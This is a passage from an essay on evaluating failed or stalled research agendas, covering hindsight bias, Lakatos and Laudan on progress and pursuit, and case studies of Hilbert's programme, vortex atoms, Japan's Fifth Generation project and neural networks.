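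Thinking about how things could have turned out differently can reduce hindsight bias. Slovic and Fischhoff asked some people who knew an experiment's result to explain how it could have given the opposite one, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) found little hindsight bias among 112 online workers and 166 psychology students who read about four published studies. All of them had to explain an alternative result before rating how surprising the real one was. Munnich and colleagues suspect that this removed the bias, but they couldn't test this because they had no group that skipped the explanation.

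The alternatives have to come to mind easily. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna and others, also about the Gurkha war. People who had to give two thoughts about an alternative outcome found it more likely, but people who had to give ten found it less likely, apparently because the difficulty of finding ten made it seem far-fetched. Someone reviewing a failed agenda might therefore do better to write down one or two plausible ways it could have succeeded than a long list.

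Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others, who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a rating. A reviewer of a research agenda could do this by reading the founders' reasons for starting it before reading any account of how it ended.

Those reasons should come from records of the time. A written forecast shows what somebody predicted, which the person may later misremember, as the study of Nixon's trips found. Later histories are less reliable, since psychologists have found hindsight bias even in Wikipedia articles. But records from the time do not remove the bias alone, because a reader who knows the outcome still decides which passages matter, as Fischhoff's students did with the facts about the war.

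The surest remedy is to use evaluators who don't know the result. Fischhoff's uninformed students could not have been influenced by an outcome they had never heard, so relying on their judgements would have avoided the whole 10.8-point shift. To do the same for research, you could give mathematicians from another field several proposals from the same year, some for agendas that succeeded and some for agendas that failed, and ask which deserved funding. This would be hard to arrange for agent foundations, because even mathematicians who have never heard of MIRI would know that AI companies went on to build powerful systems without a theory of ideal agents.

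## How do philosophers of science judge a stalled programme?

Philosophers of science have tried to judge a research programme by how it develops, without waiting to see how it ends. The best-known attempt is by Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics. Karl Popper, whose work Lakatos built on, thought that scientists should state in advance what result would refute their theory, and give the theory up if that result occurs. Lakatos objected that good scientists don't behave like this. When Newton published his theory of gravity, it was known that the theory could not properly explain the Moon's motion, but his followers were right to keep it.

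### New facts and patches

In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) divides a programme into a hard core and a protective belt. The core contains the claims that the programme's members have decided not to give up. For Newton's followers, these were his three laws of motion and his law of gravity. The belt contains the assumptions that members are willing to change, such as how much the atmosphere bends light or how many planets there are. When a prediction fails, members blame the belt rather than the core, a choice that Duhem's argument allows.

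A programme also has a heuristic, a plan for what to work on next and how to improve the current model. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed sun. He then let the sun move, added more planets, gave them all a size and let the planets pull on each other. He knew that his early models were false and roughly how he would replace them, so he didn't need observations to refute them.

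Lakatos calls a research programme progressive if each change to its auxiliary assumptions predicts some new fact and observation at least occasionally confirms one of these predictions. He calls it degenerating if the changes only accommodate facts already known, or if the new predictions keep failing. In the 1840s astronomers explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by supposing that there was another planet, and they found Neptune close to where their calculations put it. They later tried to explain the odd motion of Mercury in the same way, but nobody ever found the planet they proposed, Vulcan. Both proposals predicted something new, and astronomers could learn which was successful only by searching the sky.

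Lakatos also counts a programme as degenerating if its members get new predictions from unconnected patches that don't follow from their plan.

One of his most detailed examples is the theory of the atom that Niels Bohr began in 1913. Ernest Rutherford had pictured the atom as a tiny solar system with electrons circling a nucleus, but the accepted theory of electromagnetism implied that such an atom would collapse. Bohr put this problem aside and postulated that electrons keep to certain orbits and that an atom emits light only when an electron jumps from one orbit to another. These postulates contradicted the accepted theory, but the comparison with the solar system gave him a plan. He would start with hydrogen, which has one electron, and assume a circular orbit and a fixed nucleus. Then he would remove these simplifications and go on to larger atoms.

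Bohr's first model gave the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits. Physicists already knew two series of these wavelengths, and the model predicted others, which experimenters found in 1914, 1922 and 1924. But the model did not allow hydrogen to emit a series that Pickering had discovered in the light of a star and Fowler had produced in a tube of hydrogen and helium. Bohr replied that this light came from helium atoms that had lost an electron. He predicted that the series would also appear in a tube of helium and chlorine, with no hydrogen, and it did.

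Fowler then pointed out that the measured wavelengths differed from the ones Bohr had calculated. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, whereas the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of gravity. When he corrected for this, his figures agreed with the measurements, and Fowler conceded. In 1915 Arnold Sommerfeld replaced Bohr's circular orbits with ellipses and took account of relativity, which explained why some of hydrogen's lines are double.

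By the mid-1920s the changes were harder to justify. Bohr's formula for the light from certain molecules contained the term m², which did not fit the measurements. His followers replaced it with m(m + 1) only because that fitted. In 1925 Goudsmit and Uhlenbeck explained some other double lines by supposing that the electron spins, although its surface would then have to move faster than light. Meanwhile Louis de Broglie had started a rival programme, wave mechanics. It explained Bohr's rules about orbits and led to the discovery that electrons behave like waves when they bounce off a crystal. Wave mechanics soon replaced Bohr's programme.

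Lakatos calls Bohr's programme spectacularly successful, although it was degenerating within about twelve years. So on his account, a programme can degenerate without having been unsound from the start.

Lakatos treats the electron's spin inconsistently in this history. He includes it among the refinements that Bohr planned at the outset, but admits in a footnote that Bohr accepted the idea only in 1926. He defends including it by arguing that spin fits naturally into the plan. Yet when he describes the programme's decline, he lists the proposal that electrons spin among the signs of trouble. A historian who knows that physicists later accepted spin can present it as part of a plan, while a critic in 1925 could have called it a desperate patch. Anyone who applies Lakatos's test to a failed agenda should therefore compare its later changes with the plan that its founders actually wrote down.

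### A test without a deadline

Lakatos does not specify how long a programme may degenerate before its members should leave, and some programmes have recovered after a very long time. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chemists kept measuring fractional weights, such as about 35.5 for chlorine. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and tried to purify them better, but some chemists lost patience, and in 1860 Jean Stas declared the idea baseless. Fifty years later Rutherford's school realised that a pure element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights, which chemical methods cannot separate. Prout's idea then became a cornerstone of atomic theory. Lakatos concludes that there was never a rational reason to eliminate the programme, though he admits that the decisive step came from a distant programme and not from Prout's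 supporters.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that such cases made the test useless. He raised the objection in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970). The test has practical force only with a time limit, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a longer advance. But any time limit would have ended some programmes that later recovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains Feyerabend's point by describing a state where the police may call people criminals but may never arrest anybody, which would be hard to distinguish from anarchy.

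The entry also describes a case that embarrassed Lakatos's own school. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its rival, which explained them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that people scored far higher than their parents' and grandparents' generations had, a difference that heredity could not explain, and this put the environmental programme ahead. Lakatos's account allows for such reversals, but a funder who had acted on Urbach's verdict would have stopped supporting the programme that turned out better.

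Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do about it. People may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they don't deny its poor record. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game", he wrote, but irrational to deceive yourself about the risk. He therefore thought the scores of competing programmes should be publicly displayed at all times.

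This is a good rule of honesty, but Lakatos added that people who stay with a degenerating programme can mostly do so only in private, since editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money. This advice works much like the time limit he had declined to set, because few programmes can recover without journals or money.

It is also hard to combine with Lakatos's view that young programmes deserve protection, since they may need decades before they predict anything new. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules seemed to lag behind its rival for decades, until Einstein and Smoluchowski's work on the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid put it ahead in 1905. A foundation that looked at it twenty years earlier would have had trouble telling a slow start from a decline. Lakatos leaves such decisions to common sense, and compares the people who make them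 to a jury that a judge has told what to look for. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its 2026 revision, Feyerabend's dilemma has no agreed answer.

A funder can instead set a time limit from the cost of the work and the value of the alternatives, as in the earlier calculation of a stopping rule. Because these can differ between funders, two funders can agree that an agenda is degenerating and still be right to stop at different times. At each review, they can use Lakatos's test to distinguish recent changes that led to something new from those that only repaired a failure.

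Applied in retrospect, the test can show roughly when an agenda stalled and whether its researchers admitted it, but not whether they were right to start, because at the start there were no changes to judge. To judge the decision to start, we need a way to assess a proposal that has no record yet.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), distinguishes accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it. Lakatos tends not to separate these two decisions. Laudan thinks scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, minus the difficulties it has created. But he argues that it is always reasonable to pursue an approach that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if its total is still small. In the early seventeenth century, Galileo's physics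 had solved far fewer problems than Aristotle's, but it was catching up quickly.

Suppose an old approach has solved 100 problems and solves one more each year, while a new one has solved 10 and solves five more each year. On Laudan's account, scientists should accept the old approach for now, though it makes sense to work on the new one. At these rates, the new approach would overtake the old one after about 23 years.

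Laudan's measure suits theoretical work better than Lakatos's, because it does not require new facts. Removing a contradiction or a confusion from a theory also counts as solving a problem. Laudan is also lenient towards an agenda without competitors, because he counts an unsolved empirical problem against a theory only when a rival has solved it.

The rate at which a programme solves problems is hard to measure. A mathematician can divide one problem into ten lemmas and appear to progress ten times as fast. Someone also has to decide how much each problem matters, and the people who know enough to decide are often the ones working on it. A high rate may only mean that the easy problems came first, and a proposal that nobody has worked on yet has no rate to measure.

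Later philosophers have looked for other reasons to pursue an idea. Daniel McKaughan, in *From Ugly Duckling to Swan* (2008), finds several in the work of Charles Sanders Peirce, the nineteenth-century American philosopher. Peirce described "abduction", which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. McKaughan argues that abduction recommends which hypothesis to test first, though many readers take it to show that the hypothesis is probably true. He also argues that Peirce wanted scientists to consider the money, time and effort a test would take.

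A quick test can justify starting with an unlikely idea. Suppose one hypothesis has a 50% chance of being right and takes a year to test, while another has a 5% chance and takes a day. Testing the likely one first takes 365.5 days on average, because half the time you also need the extra day. Testing the unlikely one first takes about 348 days, because one time in twenty you avoid the year-long test.

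Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer, in *Epistemic Justification in the Context of Pursuit* (2014), ask instead how coherent a young theory could become. They consider whether it could explain a significant range of facts, how closely its parts support each other, and whether its supporters have the means to develop it and deal with its problems. A theory can do well on these criteria while still conflicting with much evidence. In 2012, Šešelja and Erik Weber had assessed continental drift in a similar way and concluded that it was worth pursuing in its early decades, when most geologists rejected it. If they are right, du Toit's persistence was reasonable by the standards of his own time and not merely lucky.

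Will Fleisher, in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022), explains that such considerations are reasons to work on a theory but not evidence that it is true. Researchers have a reason to work on a theory that is easy to test, offers a useful analogy or suggests new experiments, because doing so would help the inquiry succeed. Soares and Fallenstein gave a reason of this kind when they chose problems that few others were working on.

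Jamie Shaw, in *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022), is more sceptical of attempts to set standards for which ideas deserve pursuit. The history of science gives these doubts some support. Nobody in 1860 could have foreseen the discoveries that would rescue Prout's idea, so no estimate of its promise could have included them. Philosophers who test their criteria on continental drift also know that the theory was eventually accepted, and may give more weight to the strengths that turned out to matter.

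But this scepticism has less force against some criteria than against others. It is very hard to foresee how fruitful an idea will be, but a funder can check today whether it has a cheap first test, whether its supporters have a method for their next problem, and how many people already work on it. A funder who rejected all such criteria would still have to choose among proposals, perhaps by drawing lots. A lottery would give a perpetual motion machine the same chance as a promising new theory, unless somebody first used criteria to remove the hopeless entries.

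### What counts as progress in mathematics?

A mathematical programme makes few predictions that can be checked by observation, so Lakatos's test needs some adapting. His earlier work on mathematics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, provides much of what is needed. His example is the conjecture that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

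You could save the conjecture by restricting it to solids without holes, but this would exclude some solids that fit it. A cube with a square hole drilled through it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 is again 2. If you kept making exceptions, you might end up claiming only that the sum is 2 for every solid whose sum is 2. It is better to look for a general relation between corners, edges and faces that also covers solids with holes. Mathematicians could then learn about solids they had not considered, instead of only protecting what they already believed.

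Lakatos originally did not count a fact as new if it was already known. His colleague Elie Zahar pointed out that this excluded the odd motion of Mercury, which astronomers had known about for decades before Einstein's theory of gravity explained it. Zahar proposed, and Lakatos accepted, that a known fact also counts if nobody designed the core of the theory to explain it and no rival predicts it. For mathematics, this suggests asking whether a definition devised for one problem also helps with problems its inventors did not have in mind. The logical induction criterion did this when it implied properties that its inventors had not designed their algorithm to have.

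Such a success is one example of an unexpected link between problems, which is good evidence when the problems come from different people with different purposes. In the 1980s mathematicians showed that Fermat's Last Theorem, a seventeenth-century claim about whole numbers, would follow from a modern conjecture about elliptic curves, and in the 1990s Andrew Wiles used this link to prove it. But people who look hard for links will find some that mean nothing. In 1596 Johannes Kepler noticed that the five regular solids could be nested to roughly match the spacing of the six planets then known, and he thought he had discovered the plan of the universe. Links among an agenda's own problems are weaker evidence, since the same few people may have chosen all the problems with the same tools in mind.

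Use by outsiders avoids part of this difficulty, because people who don't share the agenda's main aim have no reason to overrate it. Lakatos suggests crediting a programme with the mathematics it inspires, as Newton's inspired the development of calculus. Yet calculus would have been just as useful to engineers if Newton had been wrong about gravity. Outside use shows that a result is valuable, and may justify the work, but it doesn't necessarily bring the agenda closer to its main aim. A lack of outside users is not strong evidence against an agenda if its founders deliberately chose neglected problems or its results are hard to understand.

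An agenda can also progress by replacing a vague question with an exact one, because researchers can then tell whether they have answered it. People who argued about whether the picture frame was really an exception, for example, had to decide what they meant by a solid. But the exact question may differ from the original one. An economist who wants to know whether people are happy may measure their incomes instead. The only real check is to see whether the answer helps with the original problem. Until somebody does that, an agenda whose questions keep getting more exact may be making progress or moving away from its aim.

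Impossibility results can save others years of wasted work and show which assumption has to be dropped, even though they look like failures. They are hard to dismiss as propaganda, since researchers seldom set out to prove that they can't have what they want. But how much such a result excludes depends on its exact conditions. Nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with compasses and an unmarked ruler, but a method attributed to Archimedes does it with a ruler that has two marks on it. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that angles can't be trisected by other means. A researcher can easily prove that something is impossible under conditions that nobody needs to accept. An impossibility result is most valuable when people with the practical problem really face those conditions, or when it leads somebody to a method that works under different ones.

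## What became of earlier programmes that missed their main aim?

### Hilbert's programme

In 1931 an impossibility result ended David Hilbert's programme, which he had thought nearly complete. Around 1900 mathematicians had found contradictions in the theory of infinite sets. Bertrand Russell, for example, asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. L. E. J. Brouwer concluded that mathematicians should give up some of their usual reasoning about the infinite. Hilbert wanted to keep all of it and prove that it could not lead to a contradiction.

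Zach (2005), in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, describes the two-part plan that Hilbert proposed in 1921. Mathematicians would first write classical mathematics as formal systems, with exact axioms and rules. They would then prove that these systems could never yield a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The proof had to be finitary, using only elementary reasoning about finite things such as strings of symbols. This requirement reduces the circularity of using mathematics to justify mathematics, because a proof about infinite sets is itself a finite list of symbols, and you can reason about the list without believing in the sets. You also don't need to check every possible derivation, just as you can prove that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one without having to play every possible game of chess.

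Hilbert had reasons to be confident. By 1913 Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had written a good deal of mathematics in formal notation, and Hilbert's group soon had finitary consistency proofs for some simple systems. They also had a promising technique for harder ones, the epsilon substitution method (Zach 2026, *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*). A claim such as "some number has property A" refers to infinitely many numbers. Hilbert replaced it with a claim about a single term, which stands for a number with property A if there is one. Any given proof contains only finitely many of these terms, so you can look for a number to replace each. You start by putting 0 for every term, find a line that comes out false, correct the number responsible, and repeat. If this always ends, every line of every proof can be turned into a true statement about particular numbers, so no proof can end in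 0 = 1.

In 1928 Hilbert told a congress in Bologna that his colleagues Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had proved arithmetic consistent, and that little remained to be done for analysis, the theory behind calculus. But their proofs covered only weaker systems. Two years later, as Zach (2006) notes, Kurt Gödel found his incompleteness theorems while trying to prove the consistency of analysis. The second theorem states that no consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

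Löb's theorem, which underlies the five-and-ten problem, came later but gives a short proof that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. A system that proved its own consistency would prove that 0 = 1 is not provable. It would then also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because it has proved the condition false. By Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

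Hilbert needed to prove strong systems consistent using only weak, finitary methods. But finitary reasoning seems to be only a small part of arithmetic, and if the whole of arithmetic can't prove arithmetic consistent, a part of it can't either. Analysis and set theory contain arithmetic, so finitary methods can't prove them consistent.

This argument has a gap, because the formal system might be unable to express some finitary proofs. Gödel himself allowed for this in 1931. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel* describes another doubt, raised by Michael Detlefsen. The theorem covers only formulas that express consistency in a way that meets certain conditions, and Detlefsen thinks that nobody has fully justified one of them. Most logicians nevertheless accept that Hilbert's programme is impossible in its original form.

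Mackereth (2024) points out in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation* that Hilbert's school kept working on consistency proofs for decades after 1931. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent by adding one principle to finitary reasoning. He gave every proof a rank and showed how to turn any proof of 0 = 1 into another with a lower rank. His ranks are ordinals, which continue beyond all the whole numbers, but a descent from any of them must stop after finitely many steps. A proof of 0 = 1 would let you descend forever, so there isn't one. Arithmetic can't prove that every such descent stops, which is how Gentzen's proof avoids contradicting Gödel's theorem. It is also why the proof falls short of Hilbert's standard, with the infinite returning, in Zach's phrase, "through a back door".

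Later logicians achieved more of the original plan than this suggests. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, reports that most of classical analysis needs only systems that prove nothing new about arithmetic. Those systems are consistent if arithmetic is. The programme also produced Gentzen's methods of writing formal proofs, which logicians still use. It led Alonzo Church and Alan Turing to prove that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it follows logically from others. For his proof, Turing had to define what a machine can compute, and his definition became a foundation of computer science.

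Hilbert's target was unattainable, but in the 1920s nobody had published anything like Gödel's proof. Emil Post had reached a similar conclusion about incompleteness at Princeton in 1921, but his account did not appear in print until 1965. Henri Poincaré had given the best public warning in 1905 and 1906, when he objected that mathematicians could justify induction, the rule for proving things about all whole numbers, only by using induction. Hilbert replied that his proofs would use a more elementary kind. Poincaré turned out to be nearly right, since Gentzen needed a stronger kind, but his objection was not a proof, and Hilbert's reply was reasonable. The programme was therefore not unsound from the start. Hilbert's announcement in Bologna is harder to defend, because he could have checked more carefully what his colleagues had proved.

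### Vortex atoms

In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortices in a perfect fluid that fills all space. He wanted to derive all the properties of matter from the motion of this fluid. Most chemists assumed that atoms were hard little lumps, and Thomson complained that this assumption explained the properties of matter only by attributing them to the atoms.

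*The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) describes why the idea appealed to British physicists. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved in 1858 that a vortex ring in a fluid without friction can never begin or end, so it would be as permanent as an atom. Thomson saw the connection when his friend Peter Guthrie Tait showed him smoke rings in January 1867. Rings can be linked or knotted in many ways, which might account for the variety of elements. They can also vibrate, which might explain why each element gives off light of particular colours. Sodium's spectrum has a double yellow line, so Thomson suggested that a sodium atom consists of two linked rings.

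James Clerk Maxwell, the leading theorist of electricity and magnetism, admired how little freedom the theory allowed. Its supporters could not invent a new force to explain each new fact, because once the fluid was moving, the laws of fluid motion would determine everything that happened. He wrote in 1875 that the mathematical difficulties were enormous, but "the glory of surmounting them would be unique".

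Thomson's supporters even agreed on a test. Tait wrote in 1876 that physicists must reject the theory at once if somebody showed that it could not explain gravity. Nobody could apply this test, because doing so required first working out what the theory implied. Tait himself thought that calculating a general collision between just two rings might occupy the best mathematicians in Europe for two or three generations. A rule with a deadline, such as "give up if nobody has derived gravity by 1890", would have been much easier to use.

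The vortex atom theory ran into more and more difficulties. William Hicks derived a force like gravity from pulsating hollow vortices, but his theory also implied a kind of matter that repels the ordinary kind. Maxwell pointed out in 1877 that a vortex atom could vibrate in infinitely many ways. The vibrations would absorb all the energy supplied to a gas of such atoms, so the gas would need infinite heat to warm up. The young J. J. Thomson, who was no relation of William Thomson, answered by rejecting the theorem about shared energy that Maxwell had relied on. He also calculated that vortex molecules would move more slowly as a gas got hotter, whereas in the usual theory they move faster. He suggested an experiment to decide between the two theories, but apparently nobody did it.

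The vortex theory of atoms could always be adjusted to get around a problem, and Kragh concludes that it explained too much and therefore too little. In 1896, for example, George Francis FitzGerald calculated that a mercury atom would have about 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom, which was far too large. He suggested that the heavier rings might have thicker cores, or that atoms might be spherical or worm-like vortices instead of rings. This flexibility meant that the theory had lost the rigidity that Maxwell admired.

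Kelvin gave up on the vortex theory of the atom in about 1887. He had failed for years to prove that a vortex ring is stable and had come to believe that it isn't, and he could not account for magnetism or gravity. Hicks worked on the theory until 1898. No experiment ever refuted it, and Kragh describes its end as "abandonment by exhaustion".

Some of the mathematics developed for the vortex theory of atoms stayed in use after physicists gave up the theory. If elements were knotted vortices, physicists would need a list of the possible knots, and in 1876 Tait began to make one. By the mid-1880s he was publishing on knots without mentioning atoms, and knot theory is now an established branch of mathematics. J. J. Thomson had calculated which arrangements of vortices would be stable, and in 1904 he adapted these calculations for an atom made of electrons. Kragh thinks the vortex picture was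 indispensable to the work that led Thomson to discover the electron in 1897.

The theory failed because atoms are not vortices in a fluid, so even a complete mathematics of vortices would not have explained matter. But in 1867 nobody knew what atoms were, and physicists widely believed that some medium filled space and carried light. The theory also occupied little more than a dozen mathematicians and physicists. These facts suggest that it was reasonable to pursue at the start, though hardly anyone outside Britain and the United States took it up, and Helmholtz himself ignored it. Continued enthusiasm was less reasonable in the 1890s, when supporters were still blaming the lack of results on the difficulty of the mathematics.

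### The Fifth Generation project

Unlike Hilbert and Kelvin, the Japanese officials who launched the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982 had a budget and a ten-year schedule. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. A new institute, ICOT, ran the project with people on loan from Japanese computer companies.

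The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro wrote down the project's two goals when it began and repeated them in *Report* (Shapiro, 1992). One was to build integrated hardware and software for "Knowledge Information Processing", which the planners expected to be the main use of computers in the 1990s. The other was to raise Japan's prestige by doing original research and sharing it with the world. A 1983 *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* also described the project as an attempt to end Japan's habit of copying foreign science.

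ICOT based its whole programme on logic programming, in which you give the computer facts and rules, such as "Anna is Ben's mother" and "a parent's mother is a grandmother", and it answers questions by searching for a proof. The approach was attractive because the same language could express what a machine knew and how it should compute, and because many processors could work on different parts of a proof at once. ICOT planned special machines for this, with a target of 100 million logical inferences, or steps of proof, per second.

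Whether the project failed depends on which goal you judge it by. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, distinguishes four ways of judging it. An accountant would compare the results with the 1981 plan, and Bibel's impression was that ICOT had met all its core milestones, including the speed target. A journalist would compare them with what the public had been led to expect, which was far more. An economist would look at economic impact, which was probably close to zero in 1992, and would have to call the project a "total failure". Bibel preferred to ask, as a scientist, what the world would have been like without the project, and by that standard he judged it "an outstanding success".

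Bibel admitted that he might be biased, because he had shared the vision of the project's leaders since 1979. Shapiro had believed in it too, but his verdict was less favourable. He agreed that ICOT had reached its technological goals. Its supporters had also hoped that within ten years logic programming would be shown beyond doubt to be superior and commercial applications would be well on their way, and neither had happened. ICOT's applications showed the practicality of the approach, "but not its conclusive superiority". Shapiro blamed the short time left for applications and, even more, ICOT's decision to develop them itself rather than with people who needed them. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) answer the economist's complaint by saying that making Japanese industry more competitive was never the goal.

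The project produced working machines and much software, including an operating system with about 133,000 lines of code. But the software ran only on ICOT's own machines. The government decided to give it away, but Shapiro warned that it would not survive without ICOT's support. The training that researchers received may have had a more lasting effect. Bibel estimates that hundreds of young researchers learned the latest methods through ICOT and its links with companies and universities, and then took them back to their own institutions. He also regards several American and European research programmes as direct consequences of the project. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks that its main effect outside Japan was to change how governments organised such research.

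If the project had a fault, it was probably in its method, especially its special hardware. Bibel expected specialised machines to win eventually, but conceded that general-purpose machines might improve enough to cancel a specialised machine's advantage while it was still being developed. Suppose a specialised design is ten times as fast as an ordinary computer of the same date, and ordinary computers double in speed every two years. If the design takes seven years to reach users, it will be slower than the ordinary computers they can buy by then.

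Ordinary chips had been improving rapidly for well over a decade by 1982, so planners could have foreseen this problem. The Fifth Generation project is therefore harder to defend than Hilbert's programme, whose obstacle was unknown at the time. The rest of the bet on logic is harder to fault, since no other approach to AI was clearly ahead in 1982. Whether the whole project was worth $416 million depends mainly on how much you value the training and the basic research.

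### Neural networks

Neural networks were a rival approach that the planners of 1982 had little reason to fear. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify pictures. Simple detectors each check some of the dots in a picture and output yes or no. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After each mistake, a rule adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt hoped that such machines would explain how brains perceive and remember, and newspapers predicted that they would soon walk and talk. He had good reason for some confidence, because a theorem guarantees that if any weights classify all the examples correctly, the rule will find such weights after finitely many corrections.

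In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked when such weights exist. One example is a machine with two inputs, weights a and b, and threshold t that should answer yes when exactly one input is on.

- To say yes to each input alone, the machine needs a > t and b > t, so a + b > 2t.
- To say no when both inputs are off, it needs t ≥ 0, so 2t ≥ t.
- It follows that a + b > t, so the machine wrongly says yes when both inputs are on.

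Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. To tell whether a picture has an odd number of dots, at least one detector has to cover all the places where a dot could be. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, the detectors have to cover more dots as the picture grows, so a machine built from small detectors will fail on large pictures.

These theorems apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Adding a second layer solves the two-input problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a final unit fires if the first does and the second doesn't. Researchers already knew this, but they had no good way to train the earlier layers because they could not tell which unit had caused a wrong answer. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to several layers to be "sterile", though they called it an important problem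 to find out whether they were right. Many readers treated this guess as if it had been proved too. Neural networks lost most of their support in the United States, and AI researchers there concentrated on programs that manipulate symbols.

Backpropagation supplied the missing training method. It replaces all-or-nothing units with smooth ones, so a slight change in any weight changes the output slightly. It then uses calculus to work out how much each weight in each layer contributed to an error. Paul Werbos described the idea for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

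Interest revived, but in the 1990s many researchers dismissed neural networks again. Rif A. Saurous, a graduate student in Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1997 to 2002, describes this in a note that Richard Ngo included in his 2026 essay on the history of AI alignment. The laboratory's best systems were support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the boundary with the widest margin. Training one is a convex problem, like finding the lowest point of a single valley, so a computer can always reach the best solution. Training a neural network is more like searching a mountain range with many valleys, and the computer may settle in one that isn't the lowest.

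According to Saurous, the group believed that a system can generalise to new examples only if something limits its capacity to fit the old ones. Their intuitions came from problems with few dimensions. If you force a curve through many scattered points on a sheet of paper, it has to swing wildly between them. The group did not yet understand that with thousands of dimensions, the swings can lie where there are no data and do little harm.

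They also had evidence that neural networks could work. Yann LeCun, a friend of the laboratory, gave talks there and showed impressive results, but when members tried to reproduce his work, their networks failed to train. Saurous now thinks that LeCun had a "training taste" that they could not imitate. They concluded that convex methods were better because those methods had better theory and were easy to train, and each reason made the other seem stronger. The group mistook its own lack of skill for a defect in the method, though the inference was understandable, since a failure to reproduce a result usually counts against it. The statistician Leo Breiman had been less sure, and in 1995 he listed as an open question why neural networks with so many parameters don't overfit their data.

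Saurous was recalling events from nearly thirty years earlier, with some help from an AI model, and says he is still confused about parts of the story. He also knows how it ended, which may make the group's reasoning look more circular than it seemed at the time.

Faster hardware and much larger collections of data changed their minds. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The training took about six days on two graphics cards made for video games, and required roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1969 could do perhaps ten million a second, so it would have needed about 1,500 years.

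Whether the original agenda was unsound depends on how widely you define it. One layer of adjustable weights was an unsuitable method for building intelligent machines, as Minsky and Papert proved for several tasks, but the broader method of having machines learn by adjusting the connections between simple units was suitable, though decades early. A government that had spent heavily on large networks in 1970 would probably have wasted its money. Still, the critics were wrong to treat obstacles that depended on the mathematics and hardware of the day as permanent. But a wide definition can make almost any agenda look sound. Kelvin's supporters could claim that physicists who describe particles as ripples in fields have vindicated them, although no physicist now derives the elements from vortex rings.

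### What four cases cannot show

All four programmes left something useful behind, and one succeeded after being dismissed twice. This doesn't show that failed programmes usually leave something useful. People remember a failed programme because somebody famous started it, governments spent a fortune on it, or something important came out of it, and textbooks leave out most of the others.

Selective memory can distort the picture. Suppose that 1,000 programmes have missed their main aims and that 50 of them left something valuable. If historians remember half of those 50 but only 1% of the other 950, they will remember about 25 of the valuable ones and about 10 of the rest. Over 70% of the remembered failures will then have left something valuable, although the true share is 5%. To correct this, you would need a list of programmes drawn up before the results were known, as researchers have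 for drug trials. Studying the remembered cases more carefully would not be enough.

The return of neural networks is especially misleading in this way. Anyone working on an unpopular idea can cite it, including people whose ideas will never work. To learn how much it counts against an idea that experts dismiss it, you would have to know how many of the ideas experts dismissed in 1969 have since come back.

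Hand-picked cases can still refute a general claim, because one good counterexample is enough. Hilbert's programme shows that a reasonable agenda can have an impossible target, and neural networks show that a long stall does not prove that a method is hopeless. We can't infer from these cases how often either thing happens.

Useful by-products don't show that a programme was a good bet. Some might have appeared anyway. Johann Listing had written about knots in 1847, twenty years before Thomson's lecture, and another mathematician might have followed him without any theory of atoms. The by-products of Hilbert's programme are easier to credit to it, since he and his school had posed the question that Church and Turing answered. Even then, the right comparison is with what the same people would otherwise have done. Bibel compared the Fifth Generation project with a world in which it had never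 happened, but its ¥54 billion could have been spent on other computer science.

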